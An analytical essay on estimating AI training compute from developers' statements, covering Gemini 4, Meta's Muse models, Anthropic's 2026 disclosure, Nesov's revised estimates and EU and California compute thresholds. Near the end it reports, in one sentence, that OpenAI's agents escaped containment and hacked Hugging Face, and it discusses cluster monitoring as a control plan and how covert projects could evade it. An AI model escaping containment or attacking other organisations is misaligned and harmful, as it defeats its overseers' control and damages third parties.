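Developers' statements matter for Gemini because the available compute estimates are weak. Epoch AI lists Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25 operations and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25, both "low-precision", and gives no figures for 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. The estimate for 1.5 Pro comes from test scores and could be five times too low, which would put 1.5 Pro above Ultra. Even a statement without numbers that 1.5 Pro used less compute than Ultra is therefore useful, because it rules out the top of 1.5 Pro's range if the figure for Ultra is about right.

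### How much compute did Gemini 4 use?

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* on 22 July that the company had started "our most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4". The word "yet" means the comparison is with every earlier pretraining run at Google. If "ambitious" refers to compute, Gemini 4's pretraining uses more operations than any previous Gemini model's. The highest figure for those models on Epoch AI's list is 5.0 × 10^25 operations, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so that is the lower bound. It is probably far too low to be very useful, because Google has released several generations of Gemini since Ultra.

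"Ambitious" could also refer to the model's size or to new methods. CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026) quotes Pichai as saying that the next generation would need "much larger base models" and that Google was putting a lot of its compute into Gemini 4. Together with the earlier remark, this makes a training run with more operations very likely, but it doesn't indicate how many more.

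A FutureSearch forecast from August 2026 shows how easy it is to read too much into such remarks. FutureSearch assumed that pretraining had begun in late July on Google's largest compute budget ever, and reasoned that runs of this class take a hundred days or more. It put the median release date for Gemini 4 at 15 June 2027 and left a 2026 release outside its 80% interval. But Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a Gemini 4 model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, ten weeks after Pichai spoke.

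Pichai had said that the run had started but didn't say when. It may have been well under way by July, or much shorter than FutureSearch assumed. Argon could also have come from a different run, since Google has released at least two other Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, and Pichai didn't distinguish between them.

If the run did begin on the day of the call and produced Argon, the ten weeks set an upper bound. Suppose Google used 100,000 chips about as fast as Nvidia's GB200 (Google mostly has its own chips, called TPUs). At 40% utilisation in BF16, they could have performed at most:

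100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 6.05 million seconds = 6.0 × 10^26 operations

Pichai said Google's network can link a million chips across several sites. With that many chips, the upper bound on Argon's pretraining compute would be 6.0 × 10^27, which is 120 times the lower bound of 5.0 × 10^25. For LaMDA, the upper bound was eight times the lower. Argon's upper bound no longer holds if the run began earlier.

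Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that AI had not noticeably sped up Google's own progress. Argon still scored above the trend on Google's internal capability index. In October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

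Google's remark implies slightly more than that Argon used more compute than its predecessor. A score on the trend line would already reflect the usual growth in compute, so a score above it suggests that compute grew faster than usual. But Google gave no figure and attributed the score only partly to compute. It also had a reason to emphasise compute, because the alternative explanation was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which the report was meant to assess. The remark may refer to compute for the final run, for RL or for research in general.

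### Meta after Llama 3

Meta's claims have become harder to use since 2024. Epoch AI made a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 operations for Meta's next very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, while it was still in training. That is only 1.4 times the figure for Llama 3.1-405B, which used nearly fifty times the compute of its predecessor.

When Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, in April 2026, it made a claim about efficiency instead. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Meta's new methods could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, using less than a tenth of the operations. To measure this, Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to them and compared the operations needed to reach a given level of performance.

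Like Magic's claim, this gives an efficiency gain (more than tenfold at Maverick's level of performance) but not the amount of compute that Muse Spark used. Fortune (2026) kept close to Meta's wording and described what the new methods make possible, but *Life After Llama*, a newsletter article, reports that Muse Spark itself matches Maverick with a tenth of the processing or less. That wording could lead readers to estimate Muse Spark's compute by dividing Maverick's by ten. But the same article ranks Muse Spark fourth on a general index of model capabilities, so Meta was evidently aiming to do more than match Maverick.

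Meta's April post also charts Muse Spark's scores against "RL compute (measured in steps)". A step is one round of attempts followed by an update to the model, and it uses more compute when the attempts are longer. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning during RL. On some tests, its answers grew longer, then became much shorter, and then lengthened again. Ten times the steps could therefore take noticeably more or less than ten times the operations.

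A parameter count that Meta published in October is more informative than either claim. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as Llama 3.1-405B, but uses only 42 billion of them on each token. Pretraining therefore takes 6 × 42 billion, or about 2.5 × 10^11, operations per token. The table shows the total pretraining compute this would imply for different amounts of data.

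| Assumed pretraining tokens | Operations |
|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion (as for Llama 3.1-405B) | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 40 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 151 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Meta would have had to train Muse Spark Open on 151 trillion tokens to match the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1-405B, almost ten times as many tokens as it used for Llama. Muse Spark Open therefore very probably took less pretraining compute, even though it is twice the size and much more recent. Its total compute could still be higher if Meta used a great deal of RL.

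Three days earlier, Meta had called its new flagship models "the next step on our scaling ladder" in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Muse Spark was the first step, and Meta had said in April that it was developing larger models. So the Muse Wonder models are probably larger than Muse Spark and probably took more compute to train. The size of either increase is unknown.

### Comparisons with openly documented models

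When developers publish their models' details, readers can check compute ratios between companies. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Llama 3.1-405B took about 11.5 times as many. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, Llama 3.1-405B needed about 26 million H100-hours, compared with roughly 2.7 million H800-hours to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek could truthfully claim to have used about a twelfth of Llama's compute, measured in operations, or about a tenth, measured in chip-hours. Because the inputs are public, a reader can work out which unit either claim uses.

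Huawei's Pangu Ultra is a similar case. Epoch AI calculated from the model's size and data that training took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and notes that its developers also compared their compute with that of other models. By that estimate, Pangu Ultra used 29% as much compute as Llama 3.1-405B and 61% as much as Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which took 1.8 × 10^25 operations. If a developer's stated ratio differed much from such figures, the most likely explanation would be that the developer used a different unit or counted different training stages.

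Some apparent multiples come only from analysts' estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 to train Mistral Large 2. The near-doubling is a ratio of these estimates, not a claim by Mistral. Epoch AI based the second estimate partly on details of the first model, along with information about the training cluster and test scores, so if the first estimate is wrong, the second may well be wrong in the same direction.

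## How did outside estimates fare against Anthropic's disclosure, and what hangs on the difference?

Anthropic says outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed Anthropic's pretraining losses and said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, made the same point on X, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Many of the models took "considerably less", and the totals include RL.

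McCandlish wrote that the models under 10^26 operations include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", which rules out the possibility that only small models were below that threshold. But he didn't name any models, and "most" means that the largest ones may have exceeded it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, suggested that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable lines, used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thought the models below the threshold probably included Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0.

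Anthropic also didn't explain its accounting, so the totals may or may not include synthetic data, or earlier pretraining that a newer model builds on. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that experiments, synthetic data and RL still need enormous amounts of compute. That doesn't settle whether the totals include synthetic data, because Kaplan also lists RL, which McCandlish counts in the totals.

Anthropic has an interest in the low figure because it wants lawmakers to lower their compute thresholds. But it knows its own operation counts, so its statement is much more credible than any outside estimate.

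### Epoch AI's figures for Claude

Epoch AI has published estimates for these five Claude models:

| Model | Operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores; Anthropic's chief executive put the cost at "a few $10M's" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Remarks about cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | None given |
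| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |

Anthropic released all five models before 2026, so its statement doesn't cover them. Four of the estimates are below 10^26 anyway. Only the estimate for Opus 4 looks doubtful.

Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had used 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations. It said Opus 4, a larger model, "almost certainly" used more. It put the probable range at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 and listed 1.5 × 10^26, which is 50% above the range's logarithmic midpoint. Its only stated reason for going that high is that Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Epoch AI's own estimates for those two models differ sevenfold, so the comparison fits almost any number in the range.

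The disclosure makes the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Opus 4 somewhat less likely, because Anthropic later trained better models with less compute than that. It doesn't refute the estimate, since a developer can reduce compute from one model to the next, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. Epoch AI also labeled the figure "speculative".

### How Nesov revised his estimate

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4.x models with 3 × 10^26 operations in FP8. After the disclosure, he published a new guess and showed which assumptions he had changed. The token and operation counts below follow from his other numbers.

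| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per such parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Equivalent cluster of H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilisation when serving users | 60–70% | 40% |

He had chosen FP8 because Nvidia designed its new Rubin chips to calculate 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, up from twice as fast in its older chips. This suggested to him that the largest developers train in FP8. If Anthropic used BF16 instead, each chip did half as many operations per hour. With half as many chips as well, the total falls to a quarter of his first guess, but the chip time falls only by half.

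The ratio of tokens to parameters matters because analysts often know neither number. They assume that a developer chose the mix of model size and data that gets the best result from its compute. With a fixed ratio, the usual formula becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × ratio × parameters²

Halving the ratio halves the compute. Reducing the parameters from 650 to 450 billion divides it by another 2.1.

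The utilisation in the last row is for running the model, not training it. Nesov had judged the size of Opus partly from Anthropic's prices and profit margins. The cost of serving a token rises with the parameters used and falls with utilisation, so a smaller model at the same price would give Anthropic an implausibly high margin unless utilisation were also lower. His two guesses imply nearly the same cost, since dividing parameters by utilisation gives 650 / 0.65 = 1,000 for one and 450 / 0.40 = 1,125 for the other.

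The new figure is consistent with Anthropic's statement because Nesov fitted it to the statement. Other combinations of assumptions fit as well. With FP8 and 120 tokens per parameter, a model using about 320 billion parameters per token would also have taken around 7.5 × 10^25 operations to train, though serving utilisation would then have to be about 30%. Nesov spread the correction over several assumptions instead of putting it all on one, but a single upper bound isn't enough to determine how to divide it.

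His forecast for Anthropic's next large model also fell by a factor of four. He had expected its pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, to use 6 × 10^27 operations in FP8, and now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 in BF16.

### Why the errors pointed upwards

Random errors would have produced some estimates that were too low. One reason the estimates were too high is that analysts must rely on compute figures from other developers, who may be less efficient. Suppose two models are equally good, and the developer of the second gets f times as much out of each operation. An analyst who assigns the first model's compute to the second will overestimate by a factor of f.

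Suppose an analyst estimates that a Claude model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train because it seems as good as a competitor's model that took that many. If Anthropic's methods were three times as efficient (an invented figure), the Claude model took only 10^26. When Anthropic then announces a successor with "10x the compute", the analyst calculates 3 × 10^27 instead of 10^27. The estimate is three times too high, even though the multiple was exact and the analyst understood it correctly.

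When Epoch AI checked its test-score method by leaving out one model at a time, its compute estimate for DeepSeek-v2, whose developer is known for efficiency, was more than four times too high. Its estimate for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained more conventionally, was about a third too low. The pattern isn't perfect, since some estimates for Llama models were too high and others too low when Epoch AI left out the whole family.

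Selective disclosure probably adds to the bias. xAI has repeatedly advertised the scale of its training, which makes Grok a convenient reference point. A company that relies on better methods has less reason to announce how much compute it used, so the available reference points come disproportionately from developers who used a lot.

### Has algorithmic progress dominated?

Kaplan attributes the low totals to very fast algorithmic progress, which he says has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

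The totals are good evidence for this. Grok 3 took at least about 3 × 10^26 operations to train in early 2025. If Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than a third of that, raw compute can't explain why they are better than Grok 3. But this comparison is between companies, so it mixes progress over time with any efficiency lead Anthropic already had.

The loss curve is harder to interpret. 机器之心 lists these values from Kaplan's chart, with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of a general index of capabilities, where the report gives them:

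| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Strongest internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses are far below OpenAI's, which run from about 0.99 to 0.73. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies test on different text, so the gap doesn't mean Anthropic's models are better. Analysts also can't use the two curves to convert a GPT model's compute into a Claude model's.

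The fall in loss from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's series implies an increase in effective compute. With an illustrative scaling exponent of 0.1, the increase is about 4-fold if the lowest possible loss is zero and about 26-fold if it is 0.15. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 operations and Opus 5.5 just under 10^26, raw compute grew 2.9-fold and better methods contributed the remaining factor of between 1.4 and 9. Methods could therefore have contributed less than raw compute or more, depending on the lowest possible loss. If Nesov is right that Opus 5.5 exceeded 10^26 operations, methods contributed less in either case.

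Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although Opus appears to be the smaller line. Nesov infers that Anthropic found improvements in 2026 that roughly tripled effective compute. He infers that Opus 5.5 benefited from them but the Fable models, which he thinks share an older pretraining run, did not. More training data could also explain part of the difference.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what Kaplan means by capability. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss barely moved, but the AECI score rose by almost five points. Better RL methods or more RL compute could have caused the rise, and the chart doesn't distinguish between them.

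Compute is still important to Anthropic. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it to run the experiments they use to find better methods.

### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold applies to "cumulative" computation, which under recital 111 includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

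California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review, sets the compute threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. Some duties apply only to large developers, and lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for that category from $100 million to $500 million before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

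The treatment of synthetic data can decide a case. Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 12 trillion tokens, and a larger model with a trillion active parameters wrote 2 trillion of those tokens:

training = 6 × 100 billion × 12 trillion = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

writing = 2 × 1 trillion × 2 trillion = 4.0 × 10^24 operations

The training alone is below the EU's threshold, but the total of 1.12 × 10^25 is above it.

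One model above 10^26 operations, such as Fable might be, is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, even though most of its recent models are below that. But some of the law's duties apply only to particular models. For example, a large developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of "its frontier models", according to the law's digest in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model in this sense, however capable it is.

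Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. Nesov's revised estimate for Opus 4.x is well above that, but the threshold might not cover equally capable models for long. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. If it improves twofold a year, that will take a little over three years.

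In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* raised the opposite concern. It projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030 and warned that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds. Both arguments can be right. A fixed threshold covers more models as developers spend more, but it also misses a growing number of capable ones as methods improve. Raising or lowering the threshold solves only one of these problems.

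California law may come to depend less on the compute figure. In November 2026 a state report proposed baseline standards for all AI companies and power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The existing law also has gaps besides compute. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state found that the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

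### One claim on both sides of the line

OpenAI's "additional order of magnitude" for o3 shows how much can depend on how readers interpret a multiple. OpenAI launched o3 before SB 53 took effect, but the law's definition is easy to apply to it. This example again assumes that o1 and o3 each used 3.8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining.

| Reading | Total for o3 | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
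|---|---|---|---|
| 10x in RL, with o1's RL at 6 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 10x in RL, with o1's RL at 6 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below, by 2% |
| 10x in all of training | 3.8 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

If the multiple covers only RL, which is much more likely, o3 isn't a frontier model under California's definition. If it covers all of training, o3's training compute is nearly four times the state's threshold. Under either reading, o3 exceeds the EU's lower threshold.

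These totals include pretraining. If a law counted only the newest stage, the first two cases would come to 6 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 operations, and the first would fall below even the EU's threshold.

Reflection published its chip counts and dates for Beam, but the model's total training compute is still uncertain because it depends on how busy the chips were. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and RL may have taken 0.9 to 3.4 times as many. The total is therefore between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes the EU's threshold.

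A developer's legal position depends on what it did, not on outside estimates. The estimates matter to anyone who has to decide whether a developer failed to report a model it should have reported. An analyst who routinely overestimates will accuse compliant companies, and a regulator who has seen enough false accusations may ignore a correct one.

### Growth rates and forecasts

Chained figures also affect estimates of how fast training compute is growing. Epoch AI used a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year in its forecast, and the first model in its data above 10^26 operations was Grok 3. The trend goes back many years, so a mistake about one model hardly changes it. The growth rate since GPT-4 is much more fragile. Grok 3 came out 23 months later, and the rate between the two depends on which estimates an analyst picks:

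| GPT-4 | Grok 3 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5.0-fold |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 4.0-fold |
| 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.1-fold |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 6.0-fold |

All four pairs are consistent with the leaks and xAI's statements. A confident "5x a year" for the recent past therefore depends a good deal on which of two multiples of Grok 2 one chooses.

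The disclosure also complicates forecasts, because the best model no longer reliably comes from the largest training run. Extending the 4.6-fold trend from Grok 3 to November 2026 gives about 6.6 × 10^27 operations for the largest run. Some company may have done a run that large without announcing it, but using the trend to estimate the compute of a leading Claude model would in most cases have given a figure more than 10 times too high.

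Epoch AI also predicted around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Anthropic's statement is evidence for the lower end of that range, because Claude models make up a noticeable share of leading releases and most recent Claude models don't exceed 10^26. Epoch AI counts all models built on one pretraining run as a single model, which would further reduce the number of Anthropic models in the total if Nesov is right about the Fable series.

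Less obviously, overestimating a model's compute makes its methods look less efficient than they are, because analysts calculate efficiency by comparing what a model can do with the operations it took. If they measure progress over two years and overestimate the newer model's compute by a factor of four, they will understate efficiency growth by a factor of two a year. They would report a threefold annual rate, for example, when the true one is sixfold.

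The difference matters for proposals to control AI by monitoring large clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which would let developers share better algorithms openly, assuming that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If leading models need less than 10^26 operations, inspectors must watch much smaller clusters. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A had modelled and that a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

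Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations in BF16 and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, that is about 32,000 H100s running for three months, compared with 96,000 for the original run. A group willing to take a year would need about 8,000.
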